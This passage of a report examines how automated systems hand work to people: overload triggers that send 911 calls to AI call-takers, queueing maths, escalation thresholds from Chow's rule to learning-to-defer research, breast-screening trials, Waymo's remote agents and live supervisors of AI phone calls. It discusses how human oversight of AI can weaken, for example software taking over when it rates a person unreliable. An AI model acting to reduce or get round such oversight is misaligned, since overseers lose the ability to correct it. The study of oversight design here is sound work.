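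In American 911 systems, local authorities write most of these rules. NENA describes "policy routing rules" that let them divert calls under several conditions, in line with their mutual aid agreements. California's newer 911 network keeps its default, alternate, contingent and emergency routes in one place, according to Cal OES (2020), the state's emergency services office. A backup agreement form from the Illinois State Police lists overflow from a busy centre or a full queue as its first condition, and the backup centre must agree to accept the calls. That requirement is a useful check, because the backup centre has its own staff to protect and can object if the overflow never stops, but no such agreement is needed when a centre sends its overflow to software.

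### How often everyone is busy

The offered load is the arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time. Suppose a centre gets 100 calls an hour, each lasting three minutes on average. That makes 300 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep five people fully busy, so the load is 5. Five call-takers would not be enough, because calls arrive unevenly and staff cannot make up the time lost in quiet minutes, so the queue would keep growing.

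The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for planning call centres, gives the chance that a new caller finds everyone busy. For *N* call-takers and a load of *A*, with *N* greater than *A*, it is:

$$C = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^k}{k!}+\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}$$

The sum covers the situations where at least one person is free, and the other term covers those where nobody is. With seven call-takers and a load of 5, the sum is about 113 and the all-busy term about 54, so the chance that everyone is busy is 54 in 167, or 32%. The same model also gives the chance of a long queue or a long wait.

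| Call-takers at work | Callers who find everyone busy | Callers who find five or more on hold | Callers who wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 32% | 6% | 9% |
| 6 | 59% | 24% | 30% |

When all nine of the centre's posts are filled, a rule that turns the software on only when all staff are busy applies to 8% of calls. When a third of the posts are empty, the same rule applies to 59%, and the software becomes the normal route for any call it is allowed to take. At full staffing, calls would have to rise from 100 to about 155 an hour to reach 59%. The real figures would be somewhat lower than those in the table, because some callers hang up and the software takes over some of the work.

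Vacancies on this scale are common. The Independent Tribune cites a 2023 study by the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch that found 25% of posts in US dispatch centres were vacant, slightly more than two in nine. A vacancy can last for months, much longer than a surge in calls, which usually ends within hours.

A stricter trigger fires less often, but it is more sensitive to vacancies. In the table, an all-busy trigger fires about seven times as often with six call-takers as with nine, while a trigger that requires five callers on hold fires about 55 times as often. A centre could therefore choose a strict trigger, hardly ever see it fire in tests while fully staffed, and find that it fires far more often after a bad year for recruitment.

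### Twenty calls about one crash

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently and at a steady average rate. L’Ecuyer, Gustavsson and Olsson (2018), in *Modeling Bursts in the Arrival Process to an Emergency Call Center*, describe such assumptions as unrealistic. One reason is that several people may call about the same fire or accident within minutes.

Suppose 20 calls about one crash reach the imaginary centre at once, while five of its nine call-takers are busy. Four callers get an answer and 16 join the queue. On average, it takes about 13 minutes before any call-taker is free again, and in that time about 21 people with other problems call and find everyone busy. With seven call-takers instead of nine, it takes nearly half an hour, and with six it takes an hour.

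An hourly average hides most of the effect of the burst. The nine-person centre now has 120 calls in the hour and a load of 6, and Erlang C predicts from those averages that 20% of callers will find everyone busy. Following the calls through the burst gives about 36%.

Large bursts may be rarer than the New Orleans director's figure of 20 or more calls per crash suggests. In six months of rescue calls to Sweden's 112 line in 2016, L'Ecuyer and colleagues found 984 events that brought in at least five calls each, with an average of 6.7. Only 155 events brought in 15 or more, about six a week for the whole country, although a single event could produce over 40 calls in less than two minutes. Perhaps people in New Orleans are quicker to call, or the director had the bigger crashes in mind.

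Overload triggers are best suited to bursts of calls, because the calls are similar and the overload soon passes. But a rule that turns the system on whenever all staff are busy does so in a staff shortage as well as in a burst. A rule based on spikes in call volume, like the New Orleans district's original plan, would turn the system on during a burst but not during an ordinary understaffed shift.

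### Switching off again

With seven call-takers, the imaginary centre would become fully busy about 13 times an hour, for a minute and a half each time. If the trigger only decides where the next call goes, switching on and off this often is harmless. But switching the system on may also involve calling over a supervisor to watch the software or alerting another centre, which staff can't do 13 times an hour.

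The usual remedy is to switch the software off at a lower level than the one that switches it on. For instance, it might start when five callers are on hold and stop when the queue is empty. Every call-taker is busy throughout, so the centre still gives human call-takers priority. If the software instead kept running until two call-takers were free, it would answer some callers whom a person could have helped. In the first version, however, the first few callers on hold get no help from the software.

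Perry and Whitt (2013), in *Achieving Rapid Recovery in an Overload Control for Large-Scale Service Systems*, compare a control that switches on under overload to a thermostat and show that it can fail badly. They simulated two call centres that take each other's calls when overloaded. Each had 100 agents and received 98 calls in the time an average call lasts, so each could cope alone. But agents took ten times as long on the other centre's calls, so just three agents helping out would push their own centre's capacity below 98. When the control's thresholds were too low, the share of agents working on the other centre's calls swung between none and all, and the queues kept growing.

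That example is deliberately extreme, and the remedy was to make sharing harder to start. *A Switching Fluid Limit of a Stochastic Network* (2014) calls this repeated switching "chattering" and attributes it to inefficient sharing combined with badly chosen settings. Waiting too long to switch is also a problem. In another of Perry and Whitt's simulations, sharing could not start in a new direction until agents had finished every call left over from the old one, which took about 21 times the average call length. Allowing the switch while up to ten of 1,000 agents were still on leftover calls cut this to about nine times.

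Software that only takes work away from staff cannot cause such a collapse, but software that hands some calls back to them might. Suppose it resolves one call in ten, and each of the other nine takes a call-taker 20 seconds longer because the caller is confused or has to repeat something. If a call normally takes three minutes, the software saves no staff time overall, because the 180 seconds saved on the resolved call are offset by 180 extra seconds on the other nine.

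### Overflow to people

Other emergency and public lines also have overflow rules, but these generally send callers to another person. The rules below for 988, the American suicide and crisis line, come from *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The English rule comes from NHS England's specification *Intelligent Routing Platform* (2024), and L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe the Swedish rule.

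| Line | What starts the overflow | Who answers next |
|---|---|---|
| 988 calls | No local answer within two minutes | A counsellor at a national backup centre |
| 988 texts and chats | No local answer within five minutes | A counsellor at a national backup centre |
| 988 in Spanish | Nothing | The caller keeps waiting |
| 999 ambulance calls in England | Four minutes in the local queue | Another ambulance service |
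| 112 in Sweden | No free operator at the nearest site | An operator at another site |
| 911 calls near a crash in New Orleans | All call-takers busy, by the district's account | An AI voice with one question |

A counsellor or operator elsewhere can handle almost any call, so these lines don't need an equivalent of the 200-metre circle, but callers lose local knowledge. Officials told GAO that the 988 time limits balance short waits against giving local centres a chance to answer, because local counsellors are better at connecting callers with nearby clinics and mobile crisis teams. Spanish speakers have no overflow service because the national backup centres work only in English.

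The 988 line also publishes how often its rule operates. The state figures in 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) add up to about 22,800 overflow calls out of 499,800, or just under 5%. The share was 15% in Florida and 13% in Texas. In Ohio, which had almost as many calls as Florida, only 16 out of 17,371 went to the national backup. Demand alone can't explain the gap, and staffing probably accounts for much of it, along with the option for states to try a second local centre first.

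Texas's figures also suggest that overflow can rise faster than calls. Compared with the June figures in 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report June 2026* (2026), its calls rose by 9% in July and its overflow by 25%. That fits the pattern in the staffing example, but it is one state over two months, and Florida's figures hardly changed.

### Is it better than waiting?

The case for an overload trigger is that the call would otherwise go unanswered. Max Keenan, chief executive of the AI vendor Aurelian, told the Independent Tribune about a power outage that brought some 600 calls to a centre's non-emergency line in two hours. At three minutes each, those calls make a load of 15, three times the normal load of the imaginary centre. No public agency keeps that many spare people on shift. One caller depended on a medical device that had stopped working, and Keenan says the AI identified the call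 as urgent and transferred it to a 911 operator.

A trigger also keeps human service as the default, unlike an AI that answers first at all hours, but this difference shrinks as vacancies grow and staff are busy more often. Lake County, Indiana, uses an AI call-taker named AVA because of a critical staffing shortage rather than a passing surge, and AVA has handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026).

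One objection is that the system turns on when the fewest staff are available to back it up, as in New Orleans. In the imaginary centre, callers who aren't answered immediately wait an average of 45 seconds with nine call-takers and three minutes with six. A staff shortage makes the software run more often and also delays the correction of its mistakes.

The other objection is that overflow makes a staff shortage easier to tolerate, so managers feel less pressure to hire. Georgia's experience with 988 gives this some support. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Georgia 988 crisis line sees spike in dropped calls* reports that the share of callers who hung up reached 18% while the state's contractor was changing vendors, against a state maximum of 3%. The state later stopped counting calls as abandoned if they went to the national backup or ended within 30 seconds, so overflow calls no longer counted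 against the contractor on that measure. But the pressure didn't disappear. Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* (2026) reports that the contractor said it was hiring and that a state spokesperson said officials were still monitoring its answer rates. By July 2026, about 4% of Georgia's calls went to the backup.

NHS England made a version of the same argument when it stopped funding the 999 rerouting system, which had run since November 2022. Healthcare Management's *NHSE to scrap 999 calls rerouting system* quotes a spokesperson who said that ambulance trusts are responsible for answering calls, and that the aim was to improve call handling "so that re-routing is not needed". According to a news summary by Patient Safety Learning (2025), saving money was also a motive, and ambulance leaders were very concerned. HSJ's *Trusts step in to pay for ‘vital’ IT system cut by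 NHSE* reports that the trusts then took over the cost themselves. Their willingness to pay doesn't settle the argument, since managers who had come to rely on overflow would also want to keep it. But paying for overflow does at least give a trust a reason to reduce its need for it.

None of this evidence measures how an AI trigger affects hiring, and pressure alone may not fill the posts. Keenan, who sells the alternative, says that 80% of new dispatchers quit within two years. If that is even roughly right, many centres will be short of staff whatever they do about overflow. Switching the software off would then make callers suffer for a problem that managers can't quickly fix. It seems better to keep the trigger and make its use visible, so that managers have to explain why if it fires for half of all calls at their centre.

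### Counting how often it fires

A useful log would record each time the trigger switches on and off. For every call the software takes, the log would also record how many call-takers were logged in, how many were free, how many callers were on hold and, if the software passed the call to a person, how long the caller then waited. Comparing the log with the staff rota would show whether the trigger switched on because of a surge in calls or because of staff vacancies.

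Much of this should be easy to collect. NENA has a standard for call-processing metrics that lets different 911 systems produce comparable figures. *JSON Schema*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, includes a "QueueState" message that one system can use to send the state of its queue to another.

Publication is patchier. The 988 line comes closest to full publication, with monthly figures for every state and national totals in *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* (2026) from SAMHSA, the federal agency in charge. But the overflow count leaves out people who hang up before the transfer. In Texas in July 2026, 5,840 callers hung up, compared with 3,995 who went to the national backup, so the overflow rate should be read alongside the abandonment rate. Monthly totals also don't show whether the rule operates mainly in a few busy hours or all day.

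The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data Full Data to June 2025* (2025) covers call volumes and answering times in England, but those measures alone don't show how many calls another service had to answer. HSJ's *LAS redirected more than 12,000 calls in last two weeks* used leaked data to report the number of calls London's ambulance service redirected during one winter fortnight. A news investigation, HSJ's *Thousands of English NHS 999 calls answered in Wales*, revealed that calls were transferred to the Welsh service after waits of more than five minutes.

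The New Orleans director estimated that 90% of calls reach a human, according to Audacy, and this is the closest available figure to a firing rate for the tool there. If the AI answers the other 10%, and only when every call-taker is busy, then at least 10% of calls must arrive when no one is free. The true share would be higher, because the AI takes only calls from near a crash. If a third of all calls came from those areas, and they were no more likely than other calls to arrive when everyone was busy, about 30% of all calls would arrive when everyone was busy, nearly the same as in the imaginary centre with seven call-takers. The vendor's count of events suggests a much lower figure. The district could settle the question by publishing the monthly share of 911 calls that arrive when no call-taker is free.

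## Sending uncertain cases to a person

Unlike an overload trigger, which depends on how busy the staff are, escalation depends on how risky the case is. The standard way to set the escalation threshold is nearly 70 years old.

### Chow's rule

In 1957, C. K. Chow published a paper on machines that recognise written characters. Such a machine can guess at a smudged letter, or it can reject the letter and leave it to a person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace modern research on escalation back to this work. The rule that now carries Chow's name sends a case to a person when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of a review:

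$$p \times L > c$$

The software is wrong with probability *p*, an error costs *L* and a review costs *c*. A case goes to a person when the expected cost of an error, *pL*, is greater than *c*, so the escalation threshold for *p* is *c*/*L*. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, any case with an error risk above 5% goes to a person. Both costs must be in the same unit, which can be dollars, staff minutes or anything else.

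Suppose an office has 1,000 cases. The software has a 1% risk of error on each of 600 cases, 4% on 200, 10% on 120 and 30% on the last 80. Assume for now that reviewers are always right.

| Cases that go to a person | Number of reviews | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Risk above 20% | 80 | 26 | 3,000 |
| Risk above 5% | 200 | 14 | 2,400 |
| Risk above 2% | 400 | 6 | 2,600 |
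| All | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The first 80 reviews prevent 24 errors, while the last 600 prevent only six. Chow's threshold of 5% gives the lowest total cost, but 14 people still receive a wrong decision.

The threshold depends heavily on who decides what an error costs. An office that counts only its own costs, such as handling appeals, will set a higher threshold than a claimant who might lose a month's rent. If the true cost of an error were 250 instead of 100, the threshold would be 2% and the office would have to review twice as many cases.

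### Confident mistakes

The rule also depends on calibration. Suppose the 600 cases that the software rates at 1% risk really have an 8% risk. They contain about 48 errors instead of six, and none reach a person. Reviewing all 600 would have cost 3,000 and prevented 4,800 in losses.

Risk estimates must be well calibrated and also separate the risky cases from the safe ones. If software gives each of 1,000 cases a 5% risk of error and 50 turn out wrong, its estimates are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which cases to escalate.

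Even a well-calibrated system that separates cases well will make some mistakes with high confidence, and a threshold cannot catch those. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports on an AI system that scored 13,896 past mammograms from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. The sample deliberately included many cancers, 1,254 in all, and 26 of them got a score of 1.

If a clinic had let the software clear every examination that scored 1 to 3 without a radiologist looking, radiologists would have had 5,294 fewer examinations to read, or 38% of the sample. The software would have missed 53 cancers. Of these, 47 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, so the original screening had missed them too. The other six would have been additional misses, out of the 949 cancers that radiologists detected at screening.

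That looks like a good trade-off overall, although the six women would probably disagree. Some studies choose the cut-off to reach a target workload. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of such studies, describes a 2023 simulation that cleared examinations with scores up to 3 because this would exclude about half of them. Chow's rule would instead base the cut-off on the harm of a missed cancer, whatever the resulting workload.

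A single threshold can also serve one group much worse than another, even when the system is well calibrated overall. Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 benefit claims a 3% risk of error and, as predicted, decides 30 of them wrongly. Employees filed 900 of these claims, with 18 errors (2%), and self-employed people with irregular incomes filed 100, with 12 errors (12%). If the office sends claims to a person only when the risk is above 5%, the software decides all 1,000. The error rate for the self-employed is six times that for employees and well above 5%, so under the office's rule a person should have reviewed all their claims.

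Checking calibration separately for each group would reveal this, if the office knows which groups to check. Lowering the threshold to 2.9% for everyone would also fix it, but would require 900 reviews that aren't worth doing under Chow's rule.

### When the person is wrong too

Reviewers make mistakes, so a review is only worth its cost if the person is sufficiently more accurate than the software. If *q* is the probability that the person is wrong, the rule becomes:

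$$(p - q) \times L > c$$

In this example, an error costs 100 and a review costs 5. On an application with a barely legible document, the software might have a 40% risk of error and a caseworker 38%, so a review would reduce the expected cost of errors by only 2. On a claim with contradictory income records, the software might have a 12% risk and the caseworker 2%, so a review would reduce it by 10. The software should therefore decide the first case itself and escalate the second, even though it is much more likely to be wrong about the first.

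Learning to defer is a family of methods that train software to make this comparison. In the standard version that Mou and colleagues describe, one component predicts the answer and another decides whether to hand the case to a person. If reviews cost nothing, the best policy is to hand over any case where the person is at least as likely to be right as the software. Madras and colleagues, who set out the approach in 2018, showed that accounting for an expert's strengths and biases can improve both accuracy and fairness compared with a fixed rejection rule.

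*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows how best to assign cases when people can take only a fixed share of them. Each case goes to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price" on that person's or model's time, which rises when either gets more than its share. If the person is better at everything, the person should get the cases where their accuracy exceeds the model's by the most, which may not be the hardest ones.

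To estimate where people do better, the software needs past cases that record the details of the case, the person's decision and the right answer. Many offices learn the right answer only if somebody appeals. The estimates also depend on the staff who made those decisions, so they may soon be out of date if turnover is high.

A person's accuracy also changes during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that people become more accurate during a short warm-up, then less accurate as they handle more cases in the session. Their software counts these cases. Every escalation adds to the count, so sending an easy case to a person now makes that person slightly less accurate on a hard case later.

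For a realistic fatigue curve, Zhang and colleagues used figures from a 1997 study of mammogram reading by Cowley and Gale. Radiologists' recall (roughly, the share of cancers they caught) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. If the decline were steady, software with a recall of 72% would have higher recall than the radiologist after about 50 readings.

The fatigue-aware method outperformed older ones at every level of automation, but the tests used only simulated people. Even in the test with the 1997 curve, the cases were images of colon tissue, and the software generated the simulated person's errors at random. The method also assumes that nobody recovers within a session. In a hospital, a radiologist who is tiring after 50 mammograms could take a break, which may be cheaper and safer than giving the difficult scans to a machine.

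Mou and colleagues instead have the software track how often the person has recently been right. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tires over the working week, this raised the average score from 0.792 to 0.836, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller. They also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and that letting software take over whenever it rates the person as unreliable reduces human oversight, even when the software is making the mistakes.

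### A queue for the expert

All of these rules assign the same burden to every review, regardless of how many cases are waiting. But one more review causes more delay in an office with 300 cases waiting than in one with none, because every case behind it has to wait longer.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, build this into the decision. Their model, from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has a large language model that answers queries and a group of experts who are always right but can handle only so many cases. In each round, at most one query arrives. The language model produces an answer and a confidence level, for example by answering several times and counting how often the answers agree. The system then either releases the answer or puts the query in the experts' queue. The cost of a round is:

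$$c_{\text{hold}}B + c_{\text{exp}}A + c_e(1-A)(1-Y)$$

*B* is the backlog at the start of the round. *A* is 1 if the system escalates the query and 0 if it releases the answer, and *Y* is 1 if the language model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each waiting query costs *c*<sub>hold</sub> per round, each escalation costs *c*<sub>exp</sub>, and each wrong answer released costs *c*<sub>e</sub>. The total also includes the cost of clearing any queries left in the queue at the end.

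The best policy looks like Chow's, except that the price of a review now includes the extra waiting it causes. Saketos and colleagues call the full price the marginal cost of deferral, *M*, and they express the threshold as an accuracy:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{M}{c_e}$$

The system escalates a query if the language model's accuracy at that confidence level is below *τ*. As the backlog grows, each extra case causes more waiting, so *M* rises and *τ* falls. The system then escalates a query only if its risk of error is higher than was previously required.

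Suppose an error again costs 100, a review costs 5, and each waiting case costs 1 per round. The last case of the day arrives, and from then on the expert will clear one case per round. If 15 cases are ahead of it, the new case will wait 15 rounds, so reviewing it costs 20 in total, 15 for the wait and 5 for the review.

| Backlog | Full cost of a review | Accuracy threshold | Same threshold as error risk |
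|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 15 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| 45 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Full | No review possible | None | None |

A case with a 10% error risk goes to the expert when the queue is empty. With 15 cases waiting, the machine decides it, because the expected loss from an error is 10 and a review would now cause a loss of 20. The queue would usually have a stronger effect earlier in the day, since an extra escalation would also delay later cases.

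In the office with 1,000 cases, a review cost of 20 would cut the number of reviews from 200 to 80 and raise the number of errors from 14 to 26. The total cost would be 4,200, compared with 5,400 under the old threshold, so the rule is right by its own measure. But 12 more people would get a wrong decision, even though their cases are as doubtful as they would be on a quiet day. The rule also means that a manager who leaves a post empty raises the threshold for review, just as an empty post makes an overload trigger fire more often.

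When the queue reaches its maximum length, the system can no longer escalate cases, so it sends out the language model's answer however unreliable it is. This happens because the system was given only these two options. A real benefits office can also leave a claim undecided until somebody has time. The delay is bad for a claimant who needs the money this week, but it may be better than a refusal with a 50% chance of being wrong.

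Social media companies have a more extreme version of this problem. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook showing 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer per month. Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper one, keeps posts that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

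Fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time in quiet hours and overwhelm them in busy ones. Suppose the middle band catches 2% of posts and the reviewers can handle 1,000 an hour. At 50,000 posts an hour, the reviewers just keep up. At 80,000, the backlog grows by 600 every hour, and at 30,000 the reviewers have time to check another 400 posts an hour that the software is deciding alone. A late review may also be worthless, because by then most of the people who will ever see a harmful post have already seen it.

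Lykouris and Weng's alternative compares the expected loss from relying on the software with the number of similar posts already waiting, and sends the post to a person only if the weighted loss is larger. This can lower the threshold for review as well as raise it. It also corrects a second flaw in the usual method, which treats the most uncertain posts as the most important. If left up, a post with a 50% chance of being a rude joke, with a harm of 1, has an expected loss of 0.5. A post with a 5% chance of being a credible threat, with a harm of 100, has an expected loss of 5, so it should get higher priority for review even though the software estimates a 95% chance that it is harmless.

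In simulations, Lykouris and Weng's method did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion. However, both their method and the KTH model assume that reviewers are always right, and a reviewer with a long queue may rush and make mistakes.

### No review, no label

Only cases that a person reviews get a label, which records whether the software was right. This limitation can lock in an early mistake, so Saketos and colleagues design their method to account for it.

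Suppose that a language model is right 80% of the time at a certain confidence level, but nobody knows this yet. If experts review the first three answers at that level, there is a 51% chance that all three are correct. If the system then stops escalating such cases because of this result, it will get no more expert labels for them, and nobody will discover that one answer in five is wrong.

The KTH algorithm avoids this by assuming the worst that the evidence allows. After *N* reviews at one confidence level, with a share *ĥ* of correct answers, it uses the lowest accuracy *q* that satisfies:

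$$N \cdot \mathrm{kl}(\hat{h}, q) \le \log T + \log\log T$$

*T* is the total number of rounds, and kl measures how far *q* is from the observed accuracy. With 50,000 rounds, 19 correct answers out of 20 count as an accuracy of only about 42%, while 190 out of 200 count as about 83%. At a new confidence level, the system therefore escalates many cases at first, unless the queue is too long, and only gradually decides more of them itself.

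Saketos and colleagues prove that having to learn the accuracies adds little loss in the long run. If every confidence level is clearly on one side of the threshold, the added loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They tested the method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts couldn't keep up, and none when they cleared each case before the next one arrived.

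The proof assumes that the language model's accuracy at each level never changes. Real caseloads change, for instance when a new law makes a common type of claim harder to judge. By then the system may have stopped escalating those claims, in which case a drop in accuracy would go undetected.

Random checks, like those in German tax law, are the obvious remedy. Suppose the software decides 1,000 high-confidence cases a day with a 2% error rate, and the office reviews ten of each day's cases at random. The reviews then find one error every five days on average. If the error rate jumps to 20%, they find about two a day, and somebody should notice within the week. The reviews cost 50 a day, compared with 18,000 a day for the 180 extra errors.

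A long backlog makes it tempting to drop such checks first, since most find nothing. Lykouris and Weng's design protects them by giving priority to posts that the software needs to learn from, but it allows only one such post in the queue at a time. That seems a sensible compromise for a benefits office too.

### One radiologist or two

The best evidence on a real threshold comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to one in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the main results.

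The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*, the vendor set the scale so that roughly 10% of examinations get each score. A score of 10 therefore means that an examination is among the riskiest tenth, and isn't a probability of cancer.

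This makes the workload easy to predict. For every 100 women, 90 need one reading and ten need two, which makes 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The trial measured a reduction of 44.2%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that brings together the trial's three sets of results.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
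| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists working with the AI found 29% more cancers with little more than half the reading and no more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but chance could easily explain this 12% drop. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that the rate would be no more than 20% higher with AI, and the top of the interval, 18%, is just inside that limit.

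With about 53,000 women in each group, the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. The next screening round would probably have found some of the other 60 or so extra cancers, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither breast cancer deaths nor such overdiagnosis.

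A single cut-off does not seem to have worked much worse for some women than for others. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. It also held for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

The trial is good evidence for this design, in which every mammogram still had at least one human reader. When the software was confidently wrong, one radiologist still read the image instead of two. The Norwegian data give a rough idea of the risk. Among the cancers that radiologists there had found at screening, 69 scored below 10, and for 21 of those only one of the two radiologists had flagged the image. With one reader picked at random, about ten of the 949 cancers would have been missed. In the Swedish trial, the AI's marks on suspicious areas may have more than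 made up for such losses, but the trial introduced the marks and the single reading together, so it can't separate their effects.

It also does not support letting software clear low-scoring cases alone, although the workload savings may lead someone to propose that next. The single reader could see the AI's score, and a low score might make a radiologist look less carefully. Experiments on reviewers' accuracy have examined this risk directly.

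### A car with a question

Robotaxis escalate uncertain cases to a person in seconds. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs remote agents who help its cars with confusing situations. A car sends an agent a specific question, the agent answers it, and the car's software decides whether to use the answer. The agents don't watch the cars continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

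Waymo gave more detail in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked several companies about their remote staff. Markey's office published the letter in the same file as a reply from the driverless truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The questions Waymo's cars send to remote agents range from whether a passenger has left the car dirty to which way to go around an obstacle. Each question can go only to agents trained for that type. A car may send a question even when it could safely go ahead without an answer, and its software resolves the "vast majority" of questions before an agent replies.

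In Chow's terms, this is a very low escalation threshold. It makes sense as long as each answer takes an agent a few seconds and agents are free. Their availability depends on how many are on duty, which was about 70 for 3,000 cars in February 2026.

Waymo's agent never takes over the driving. Tesla, however, told Markey that its remote operators may drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo argues that its method is safer because the car doesn't depend on a fast connection and can reject bad advice. In one of its examples, a car delayed following an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

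Cars can also stop, an option the KTH model lacks. Interiano writes that if nobody answers, one of Aurora's trucks should pull safely off the freeway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it makes fewer cars available when its remote staff are too busy. That seems a much better response to a long queue than letting the software decide riskier cases alone, though a stopped car can block a road.

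On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, escalated a decision to a person and received the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m., a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. State law requires drivers in both directions to stop. The Waymo, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

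The car then sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, doesn't explain why the agent got it wrong.

The car's ability to reject advice was little help here. It can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But if the car requested help with the bus because its software could not resolve the situation, the software would also have had trouble recognising a wrong answer. Escalation relies on the person being more reliable than the software, but here the car would have done better to wait.

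A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because the car drives past children who may be about to cross the road instead of waiting unnecessarily, perhaps for a minute. It would therefore make sense to require more certainty before accepting a "No", for example by asking a second agent who can't see the first one's reply. If agents wrongly said "No" to one active school bus in 200, two agents whose errors were independent would both do so for only one in 40,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because glare or an awkward camera angle could mislead both agents, but the second check would add only a few seconds to the car's wait.

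## Supervisors who watch live and step in

Remote agents like Waymo's help only when the software sends them a request. A live supervisor can also step in when the software makes a wrong decision with high confidence and so sends no request. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of supervision "real-time oversight" in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

### What the supervisor sees and can do

A supervisor of automated phone calls might have four kinds of information on the screen.

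| On the screen | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The words of the caller and the system | A frightened tone, or a word that the speech recognition got wrong |
| Alerts | Calls with a warning sign, such as a caller who repeats a question | Errors without a warning sign |
| Confidence | The system's estimate that its answer is right | Confident mistakes |
| Queue | How many calls are running and how many callers are waiting for a person | Which of them is urgent |

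Sanas, a speech technology company, has built a call centre product around this role. *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026) describes how the supervisor can listen to a call, privately guide the AI, take over the conversation and later hand it back. Private guidance avoids interrupting the conversation, but it only works if the AI follows it. Taking over is more reliable, but the supervisor then can't watch any other calls. A stop button is the fastest control, but it only helps when stopping is safe, and a caller in distress may be worse off if the line suddenly goes silent.

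### Four steps before the harm

To intervene, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide whether to step in, and act. The intervention prevents harm only if all four steps finish before the harm occurs.

Suppose an AI on a benefits line wrongly tells a caller that a missed deadline has ended their claim, and the caller hangs up 25 seconds later. The supervisor, who is following several transcripts, takes 15 seconds to notice the sentence, 12 to read back far enough to see that it is wrong, five to decide what to do and three to take over the call. This takes 35 seconds in total, by which time the caller has gone. A faster takeover button would save at most three seconds. Highlighting the sentence so that the supervisor notices it within two seconds would cut the total to 22 seconds, three seconds before the caller hangs up.

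Each step can fail for its own reasons. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people watching an AI agent operate websites, with its written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight participants said they switched between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed too quickly. Supervisors can also be slow to decide, even when the problem is obvious. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. By contrast, participants in the website study often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, which made them safer but left tasks unfinished.

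### How many cases one person can watch

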